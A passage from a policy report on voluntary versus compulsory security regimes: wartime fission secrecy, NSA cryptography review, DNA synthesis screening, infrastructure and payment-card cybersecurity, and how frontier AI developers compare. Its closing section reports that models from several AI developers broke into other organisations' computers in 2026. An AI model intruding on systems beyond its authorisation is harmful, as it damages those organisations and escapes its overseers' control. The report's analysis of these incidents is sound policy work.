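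Szilard had more success persuading colleagues to hold back particular papers, two of which mattered a great deal. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a respected physicist who oversaw the group, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it in favour of heavy water, which they never got enough of. The second paper, by Louis Turner at Princeton, explained how a reactor could produce the element now called plutonium, though Turner did not realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

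Both successes came after Joliot had published. In 1939 Fermi had argued that the first French paper left no secret to keep. He was wrong, because a bomb depended on many separate discoveries and physicists could still withhold the later ones. The carbon figure would have exposed a serious mistake in the German project, but the project had other weaknesses, so it is hard to say how much the figure would have helped.

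In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route without realizing that their work was relevant to fission. A voluntary rule can fail in this way even when everyone is willing to follow it.

The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, who ran a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Breit had already begun writing to journal editors to propose that they send him any paper on fission, which his committee would post to specialists for comment. Harmless papers would be published, and sensitive ones would go only to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no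 part, and the United States would not enter the war for more than a year.

Breit wrote on behalf of a national scientific body, whereas Szilard had been an unemployed refugee. The French and British had also stopped publishing by then, so an American who withheld results no longer risked losing the credit to them. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army as Breit's plan took effect. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

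### What the silence revealed

Soviet physicists learned from Western papers for as long as those papers were published. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, from February 1941, relied on recent research, most of it foreign, to argue that a chain reaction in uranium was possible and that the army should pursue it.

The end of publication also revealed information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, adds that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the Western project existed. The spies'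 reports probably mattered more than the missing articles.

American scientists were open about the fact that they were withholding research. A wartime item in TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and its research council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. A foreign physicist could infer from this that a secret project probably existed, but not how many neutrons carbon absorbs, so the censorship still protected the details.

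After the war, Congress replaced physicists' discretion with legal restrictions. In the spring of 1946 the army wanted to release as much of the withheld research as it safely could, according to APS News (2024), and Turner's paper finally appeared that year. But the Atomic Energy Act, passed that summer, made all information about producing atomic weapons or fissile material secret until officials cleared it, with criminal penalties for disclosure. The rule covered even ideas that private scientists came up with on their own.

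Congress made secrecy a legal requirement even though Breit's voluntary committee had done its job well. A voluntary arrangement among physicists who feared Hitler might not have held in peacetime, and by 1946 the government had a weapon to protect. Legal secrecy later failed in some cases, such as Khan's theft of centrifuge designs.

### Reviewing cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish their own powerful encryption methods, and the agency worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break or learn how vulnerable their existing codes were.

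In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society of electrical engineers that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. The society went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure their universities' legal backing. The following spring the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his invention, an encryption device, secret or face a fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no means of appeal. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that the government lifted it in June 1978 after protests.

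In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered a requirement, backed by the NSA, that researchers send every cryptography paper to the agency before publication. It rejected this partly because it had not asked for access to secret information and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

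Under the scheme it proposed, authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could without revealing secrets. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even if the committee sided with the agency, the author could publish the paper unchanged.

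Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems. He feared that voluntary review would become a first step towards compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It saw a national security risk in only two, and the authors and the agency resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of its authors seem to have taken part. But the count covers only papers that authors chose to submit, so it doesn't show what was in the others.

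The NSA was not fully satisfied, because an author who sent a paper to the agency and a journal on the same day could have copies in circulation before the review was finished. Officials most feared that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough would slip through, and they expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other subjects. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and the government agency reviewing their papers was expert in the subject. Few papers would cause the agency real trouble, so authors seldom had to give anything up by cooperating.

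Cryptography soon lost the first of these advantages. During the 1980s it grew into an international field with many commercial researchers, and the voluntary review seems to have fallen out of use without anyone formally ending it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's scientists. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

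Congress never required cryptographers to submit their papers to the NSA, so Davida's fear did not come true. The scheme may be part of the reason, since it calmed a bitter quarrel and for a time gave the agency most of what it wanted. But a compulsory system would also have been hard to defend in court under the First Amendment.

The voluntary scheme supplemented the government's existing compulsory controls and did not replace any of them. The government could still impose secrecy on patents and require licences for exports, and in the 1990s it used export licensing to restrict encryption software, including Daniel Bernstein's. It could also attach conditions to research money. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, made a grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman on condition that he hold back any potentially secret results for up to 60 days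 while officials reviewed them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the genetic sequence they want. Most orders are for harmless research, but a customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. Scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since then as a series of reactions by companies and the government.

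Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and with international sequence databases. They also check who the customer is, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. An order for a pathogen's gene is not suspicious in itself, since a vaccine laboratory may well need one. Like an AI developer running an access programme, the synthesis company has to judge whether the customer is genuine and has a good reason for the request.

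In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the consortium's founders claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) put its share at only "the majority", although membership had grown to 23 by 2022. As with chemical plants, the weak point is the companies outside the scheme. Membership is also weak evidence of how a company screens orders now, because EBRC found that companies had to demonstrate they could screen orders when they joined but did not have to pass another test afterwards.

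Careful companies spend money on screening and lose customers because of it. Many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, so skilled staff have to look into false alarms while the customer waits. A company that skips the checks can deliver sooner and charge less. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) notes that the White House has acknowledged that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

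The careful companies asked for a law, much as members of the American Chemistry Council had after adopting their Security Code. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling on Congress to make screening compulsory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A manufacturer that already screens has a commercial interest in such a law because it would raise costs for cheaper rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists the danger that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves among the main policy challenges. That danger is a reason to examine a bill's details closely, but the companies may still be right that they face unfair competition.

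### Do the checks work?

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, reported that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers and that 36 had shipped them. The buyers were real scientists, so the test does not show how the companies would have treated a suspicious stranger. But it suggests that the voluntary system does not reliably stop dangerous orders.

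In computer tests described in a study published in *Science* in October 2025, the screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, although the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The software's developers had shipped fixes before the study came out, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. This was a good result for voluntary cooperation, because few regulators could have changed a technical standard that quickly, but it gives little indication of how many DNA companies installed the fixes.

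Testers also need to agree on the right answers. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a consortium working group built a prototype test set by having four software developers screen sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. Agreement is difficult because definitions of risk are ambiguous. If a sequence comes from a dangerous organism but has no harmful function, one program may flag it while another reasonably lets it through.

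Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want companies and governments to disclose too little for a criminal to tell which provider might let an order through. This conflicts with the public's interest in knowing which companies are careless. A list of those that failed the MIT test would have put pressure on them, but it would also have shown criminals where to order. A regulator with access to confidential results could act on them without publishing the names.

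### From voluntary guidance to enforceable rules

The American government at first offered only voluntary guidance, which the consortium's protocol closely resembles. In April 2024 the White House introduced a framework under which recipients of federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from providers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

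The new policy keeps the link to funding but relies much less on companies' own statements. Its main requirements, as NTI describes them, take full effect in October 2027. A supplier to federally funded laboratories must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run its own mock attacks on software and suppliers. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

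Laboratories that buy from an uncertified supplier can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a reason to police their staff.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says the bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also welcomes the policy but says some of its key terms remain vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it. Endy also doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time.

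The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen them. A later president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

Two bills would go further. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would cover every provider selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went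 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Other governments are also promoting screening. Britain issued voluntary guidance for providers and customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers of synthetic DNA as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins also mentions an initiative in New Zealand and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. Companies that sell mainly elsewhere would have less incentive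 to do so.

### How much damage one defector can do

The three schemes faced different kinds of defector.

| | Fission results, 1939–40 | Cryptography papers, early 1980s | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | A few laboratories in several countries | A few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues | Many companies worldwide, and owners of benchtop machines |
| Rivalry | Scientific credit and research money | Scientific credit | Price and speed of delivery |
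| Ease of copying | Anyone could use a published result | Anyone could use a published method | A customer needs the physical DNA or a machine to make it |
| Effect of one defector | Reveals that result to everyone | Reveals that method to everyone | Supplies customers whom other companies refuse |

Having few holders made agreement easier but did not guarantee it. Only a handful of laboratories could do Joliot's experiment in 1939, and his refusal alone ended the plan. Cryptographers were also few, but they gave up very little, because the NSA seldom asked for changes and could not enforce them.

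Rivalry did less harm where someone found a way to compensate the people who held back. Szilard and Breit both offered physicists a dated record showing who had been first. This cost nothing and addressed one of the physicists' main worries, but it could not replace the research money that Joliot expected publication to bring. DNA companies have no similar way to make up for a lost sale, which helps explain why they want the state to impose the same costs on everyone.

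A DNA company that fails to screen its customers does less damage than a physicist who publishes sensitive research. Joliot's paper made the neutron estimate available to physicists everywhere, including in Berlin. A DNA company that fills a dangerous order supplies one customer, and other companies' checks still make the next criminal's search longer and riskier. Screening therefore helps even if some companies don't do it, provided that criminals can't easily find out which ones. Benchtop machines weaken this advantage because the owner of an unrestricted machine can make DNA without ordering it from a company.

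## Cybersecurity standards for power grids, pipelines, defence contractors and payment cards

It is much harder for outsiders to check a company's computer security than to test a DNA company's screening, which researchers can do by placing an order. Many security standards therefore rely on the company's own word. American power companies followed voluntary standards until a blackout led the government to make rules compulsory, and pipeline operators did so until a cyberattack. Defence contractors have had binding security duties for a decade, but the Pentagon has mostly trusted them to report their own compliance, and in July 2026 it suspended a plan to have outsiders check. Shops that take payment cards must meet a private standard backed by the card companies. That standard has lasted, but researchers who tested its certification process found that a shop could pass with serious security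 flaws.

### The power grid

Utilities share power lines, so a fault at one company can black out its neighbours. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, the utilities founded a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write common operating standards. NERC expected members to follow the standards but could not fine those that didn't, and compliance was uneven. By the late 1990s, electricity markets were opening to competition, which gave utilities less reason to spend money for their neighbours' benefit, and NERC was asking Congress to make its standards binding.

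Congress acted only after the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, and the local utility's operators, whose alarm software had failed, did not realise how serious the problem was. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary standards and recommended making the standards compulsory, which a 2005 law did. NERC still writes the standards, but a federal regulator approves them and companies that break them can be fined. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that one industry body writes the rules for all companies.

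The 2005 law also covered cybersecurity, although hackers had not caused the blackout. The grid is therefore good evidence that peer pressure failed to make every utility follow operating rules, but weak evidence of how well utilities would have protected their computers voluntarily. Unlike reactor owners, who had a government regulator to fear if they ignored their private inspectors, utilities that ignored NERC before 2005 had no comparable regulator enforcing its standards.

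### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. For years it published voluntary guidelines and reviewed the security of companies that agreed to it. It could issue binding orders but did not use that power to impose cybersecurity rules.

In May 2021 criminals broke into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. They locked the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers in several states found petrol stations empty. Later that month TSA ordered important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defences with the guidelines. A second directive in July required specific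 defences.

Companies complained that the July directive was too rigid for the equipment that runs a pipeline. In 2022 TSA rewrote it to require results, such as preventing an intruder in the office network from reaching the pipeline's controls, and let each company propose its own methods for the agency to approve. The directives were temporary, so TSA kept renewing them, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent regulations.

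TSA's unused power to regulate was a weak threat, because after so many years of guidelines pipeline companies had little reason to fear it. Because TSA waited for a failure before acting, officials also wrote the first detailed rules in a hurry and had to replace them a year later. An attack on one company cannot show how well the others were following the guidelines, and before 2021 TSA had no reliable way to find out.

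### Taking contractors at their word

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that since 2016 the department has required these companies to meet 110 security requirements through contract clause 252.204-7012.

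The clause made security a legal duty, but the department relied largely on self-attestation, a firm's own unchecked statement that it meets a standard. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements.

On 3 November 2026, two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government from January 2018 to October 2024 while knowing that their security fell short. The Justice Department alleged that they had no proper written security plan for their systems for much of that time and had submitted inaccurate self-assessments. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government did not identify a specific cyberattack or data breach.

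The settlement shows that self-attestation can carry a penalty, although it is not a court's finding and one case cannot show how common false claims are. The government used the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly bill it under false pretences. A contractor that exaggerates its security therefore takes a bigger legal risk than a company that exaggerates in a voluntary pledge. The penalty depends on someone discovering the exaggeration, and in this case the alleged failures went back almost seven years.

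Only two-thirds of the contractors that submitted scores to the Pentagon in 2026 were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate, according to a survey covered by Cybersecurity Dive. The median contractor thought it was 70% ready for an outside review. CyberSheath, the consulting firm behind the survey, has an interest in contractors feeling unprepared. Even so, the result suggests that honest error is a large part of the problem, and penalties for lying would do little to fix that.

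### Outside assessment and its suspension

Congress ordered the Department of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors, and in 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Small firms, which make up about three-quarters of the contractors, complained about its cost and complexity. The version the department finally adopted in 2024 has three levels.

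| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | A private assessor every three years, or the company itself if the information is not defence-related |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

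The department expected 35% of contractors to need a private assessor at Level 2 and only 2% to be allowed to assess themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). That 35% would be about 70,000 firms by GAO's count of companies, or more than 23,000 outside assessments a year. In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had not worked out what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

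Most of these assessments were due to start appearing in contracts on 10 November 2026. The Department of War suspended them on 13 July, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, it said that high costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated deadlines were driving small and new companies out of defence work. In September the department told its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from both new and existing contracts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the officers may require only self-assessments for now, but contractors must still meet the security requirements.

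The costs are a serious problem, but dropping the outside assessor may remove less than half of them. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of business are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost remains when a company checks itself. Some of that money presumably pays for defences that the 2016 clause already required. Certification would be especially expensive for a contractor that had exaggerated its compliance, because it would have to do the work it had claimed to have done.

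In September the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, objected for a different reason: "Compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment shows only how a company is doing on one day. She added that the programme had not addressed how to protect the machines on a production line. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply at least as strongly to self-assessment, which uses the same requirements and has a less independent assessor. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, told the department that contractors had already tried self-assessment and it had failed. The Cyber AB's role depends on outside assessment, but the inspector general's finding supports its claim.

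A better way to cut costs may be to protect less information. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a House hearing on 18 November at which small contractors said officials mark documents as sensitive unnecessarily or unclearly. A company may then secure a whole package of files when only a few need it. Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any fixes, said the department's own task force thought clearer marking had the most potential to reduce the number of companies affected. The task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside assessments were still on hold at the time of the hearing.

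### What contractors did after the suspension

Nobody measured how owners responded when the chemical-plant rules lapsed in 2023. Defence contractors were surveyed in the summer of 2026, and MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* summarises the results. About 78% said they were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, while 22% had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts. About a fifth had paused spending on certification. Spending on security itself held up better, with at least three-quarters reporting no change in each area the survey covered.

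The survey may overstate companies' willingness to adopt security controls voluntarily. Redspin, which published it, employs CMMC assessors, and contractors interested in certification may have been more likely to answer. The companies also had good reason to expect the requirement to return, since the department had called the suspension a pause for review. A company that had already paid for most of the preparation would have gained little by stopping.

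Large contractors also kept up some of the pressure. They subcontract work to smaller firms and can demand a certificate from them regardless of what the Pentagon requires. Only 23% of the large contractors told Redspin they were relaxing this demand, and another 40% had not decided. A big customer can therefore enforce a standard for a while after the government stops doing so, at least if its suppliers need the business.

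### How card companies enforce a private standard

Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council that publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The standard has 12 broad requirements on matters such as network security, access to data and staff policies. No federal law requires shops to follow it, although a few states' laws refer to it.

The card companies can enforce the standard because a shop needs a bank account that accepts card payments. To keep the account, the shop has to show the bank that it complies, and the bank has to show the card companies that it complies too. Without the account, a shop would lose its card sales, which few shops could survive. The card companies may also fine a shop if its failure to comply lets criminals steal card data.

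But the card companies rely on limited evidence to decide who complies. Most shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pay a company to scan their website from outside every quarter. Only large merchants need a visit from an auditor. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, found that an automatic scan could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire. For the rest, the bank depends mostly on the shop's honesty and competence. The researchers found no sign of direct legal consequences for lying on the form.

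A retailer can comply with payment card security standards and still be insecure. In 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, even though it had been certified as compliant.

### Testing the scanners

To test how much a certificate shows about a shop's security, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. Someone probing the site from outside could find 29 of these, and the standard required the shop to fix 26 of them to pass. The other six concerned how the shop stored data, which an outside scan cannot detect. The shop took no real payments, and the researchers put it online only for the tests.

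The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four approved by the card industry's council. After each scan, they fixed only the flaws the scanning company required them to fix, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed. They could then count the flaws remaining in the certified shop.

| Scanner's price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
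|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two companies using the same system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that it sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, or that a weakness in its login pages would let an attacker send commands to its database. They missed these flaws partly because automated tools have trouble detecting them.

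The scanners were also lenient about flaws they did find. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two made the researchers fix it. At least five of the six companies broke the council's guidelines in this way. The most expensive scanner gave exactly the same results as one costing a sixth as much.

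Shops buy scans because they want to pass, so a scanning company that fails too many of them may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Most of the harm from a missed flaw falls on cardholders and banks. Wackenhut had a similar conflict of interest when it supplied the mock attackers for nuclear plants that its own guards protected. The card industry's council can counter the scanning companies' conflict because it decides which of them to approve. It tests them on its own websites, changes the tests so that they can't learn the answers, and warns or removes companies after complaints. Rahaman and colleagues sent their results to the council, which passed them to the firms that run the tests.

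The experiment covered only six scanners in 2019, so today's may do better. It also did not cover auditors who visit in person and can examine databases and interview staff, though most shops never get such a visit.

### Real shops

Rahaman and colleagues also examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They could not attack these as they had attacked their own, so they checked for 17 flaws they could detect without disrupting the sites. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped the site from passing, and 43% had two or more.

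These sites were probably less dangerous than the 86% figure suggests. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of sites, was a failure to check that code loaded from another company's server had not been altered, which a criminal could exploit only by first tampering with that code. More directly dangerous flaws were rarer. For example, 14% of sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, 5% left a database port open to the internet, and none of the databases accepted a default password. The researchers also assumed that the sites had passed their scans, since banks require it. Some may never have passed, in which case the banks were at fault for not checking.

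Either explanation is bad for the regime. The card companies can cut off a shop, which is a stronger penalty than most voluntary programmes have, but they were relying on certificates and forms that missed a great deal when deciding whether to use it. The standard has survived because merchants need to take cards, so its survival is weak evidence that it keeps card data safe.

### Why visible failures can mislead

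In several industries, compulsory rules followed a highly visible failure. This happened with the power grid and pipelines, and to some extent with chemical plants, whose rules followed the attacks of September 2001. These cases alone do not establish that voluntary security usually fails and that governments eventually have to replace it.

Most of these cases are well known because they ended in law, so they cannot support that conclusion. A voluntary standard that quietly works for 30 years leaves researchers much less to study than an investigation or a new statute, which produces hearings and reports. The comparison by Mitch and colleagues has the same limitation. It covered only industries that already had a security regime, so it can help someone design such a regime but cannot show how often an industry manages without one.

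Suppose 100 industries adopt voluntary security standards, and ten of them suffer a public disaster and then come under regulation. Someone who studies only those ten will find a failure behind every law and may conclude that voluntary standards always fail, even though only 10% of the 100 industries visibly failed.

The true rate could still be much higher than 10%, because some of the other 90 may have failed without anyone noticing. Blackouts are obvious, but a contractor may not notice that a spy has copied its drawings, because it still has the originals. The payment-card study found hundreds of shops with disqualifying flaws only because three researchers went looking. Laws therefore tend to follow visible failures, which are not always the most harmful.

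A fairer study would follow every industry that had a voluntary security standard in, say, 1990, including those that never made the news. It would also need a measure of security that didn't rely on companies' own reports, such as tests by outsiders. Nobody has cross-industry data on cybersecurity comparable to the data King and Lenox had on chemical emissions.

Some of this history also doesn't fit the pattern. The electricity industry was asking for binding rules years before the 2003 blackout, so the disaster did more to persuade Congress than to persuade the industry. The Pentagon moved towards outside assessment after an audit rather than a famous disaster, then retreated because of the cost. A government may give up on checking companies even when it has evidence that their own reports are unreliable.

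## Where AI developers differ from these industries

American reactor owners are the usual model for an industry that regulates itself, but they had advantages that few other industries share. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis (2015) explained why he thought other industries could not easily copy INPO, the institute he had led. A single accident had transformed the nuclear industry. Utilities competed little because they mostly served separate regions. Their reactors used much the same technology, and they had no secrets or intellectual property to protect from one another.

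Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, have many secrets, and only partly meet the other two conditions. A thief can also copy model weights perfectly. But there are few developers, and they can cut off a customer's access immediately, whereas a chemical company or DNA maker cannot take back goods it has shipped. The table compares AI developers with four other sectors. Its entries on competition, technology and secrets are rough judgements.

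| | Nuclear power | Chemical plants | Synthetic DNA | Defence contractors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared crisis | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 | None | None | Several break-ins by AI agents, 2026 |
| Competition | Little | Strong | Strong | Strong | A race in which leads last months |
| Technology | Nearly identical | Varied | Similar | Varied | Similar, but changing fast |
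| Trade secrets | Few | Many | Some | Many | Many |
| Number | 26 utilities in 2015 | About 3,200 high-risk sites in 2023 | Dozens of suppliers | About 200,000 companies | A handful of companies |
| What a thief or false customer gets | Nuclear material | Chemicals | A physical sample | A copy of the files | A copy of the weights, or the model's answers |
| Most worrying attacker | Terrorists | Terrorists | A customer with a false story | Foreign states | Foreign states, rivals and false customers |
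| Who bears most of the harm | The owner and the public | The owner and the public | The public | The armed forces | The public |

### Would an INPO for AI work?

Three Mile Island frightened an industry that was already in trouble. Utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, and Ellis counts 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital. AI developers have had a series of smaller accidents. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The shared embarrassment may help them cooperate, because none of the four can blame everything on a careless rival.

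But these accidents have not threatened the companies' survival. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record, and its shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors tolerate some caution and do not fear the kind of collapse that brought the utilities together.

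Competition is probably the bigger obstacle. AI developers sell to the same customers worldwide, whereas a utility in Ohio could not win customers in Pennsylvania by skimping on operator training. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Progress has also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals have sped up as much, a six-week delay now puts a company about as far behind as a three-month delay did then.

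The delay also set Anthropic back more than Eadicicco's report of a pause in general release suggests. Amodei said that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January.

Frontier developers use broadly similar methods and buy many of the same chips, so they could learn a lot from one another's security failures. But a security standard for AI can go out of date in a year, whereas a reactor changes little in 30. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. Defenders have used such models too. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that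 Amodei said AI tools were finding flaws on this scale across the industry. An assessor who certified a developer in 2025 could easily have missed most of these flaws, because the best tools for finding them did not exist yet.

AI developers can't easily copy INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other utilities, because they need to keep secrets from one another. An OpenAI engineer who toured Anthropic's data centres would learn things that Anthropic wants to hide, including research methods that may be worth as much as the weights. Independent assessors could inspect the sites instead, but a chief executive may find a rival's engineer harder to dismiss. Companies can still cooperate against shared threats. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that major Western developers agreed to work together against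 distillation.

### Why weights are harder to guard than uranium

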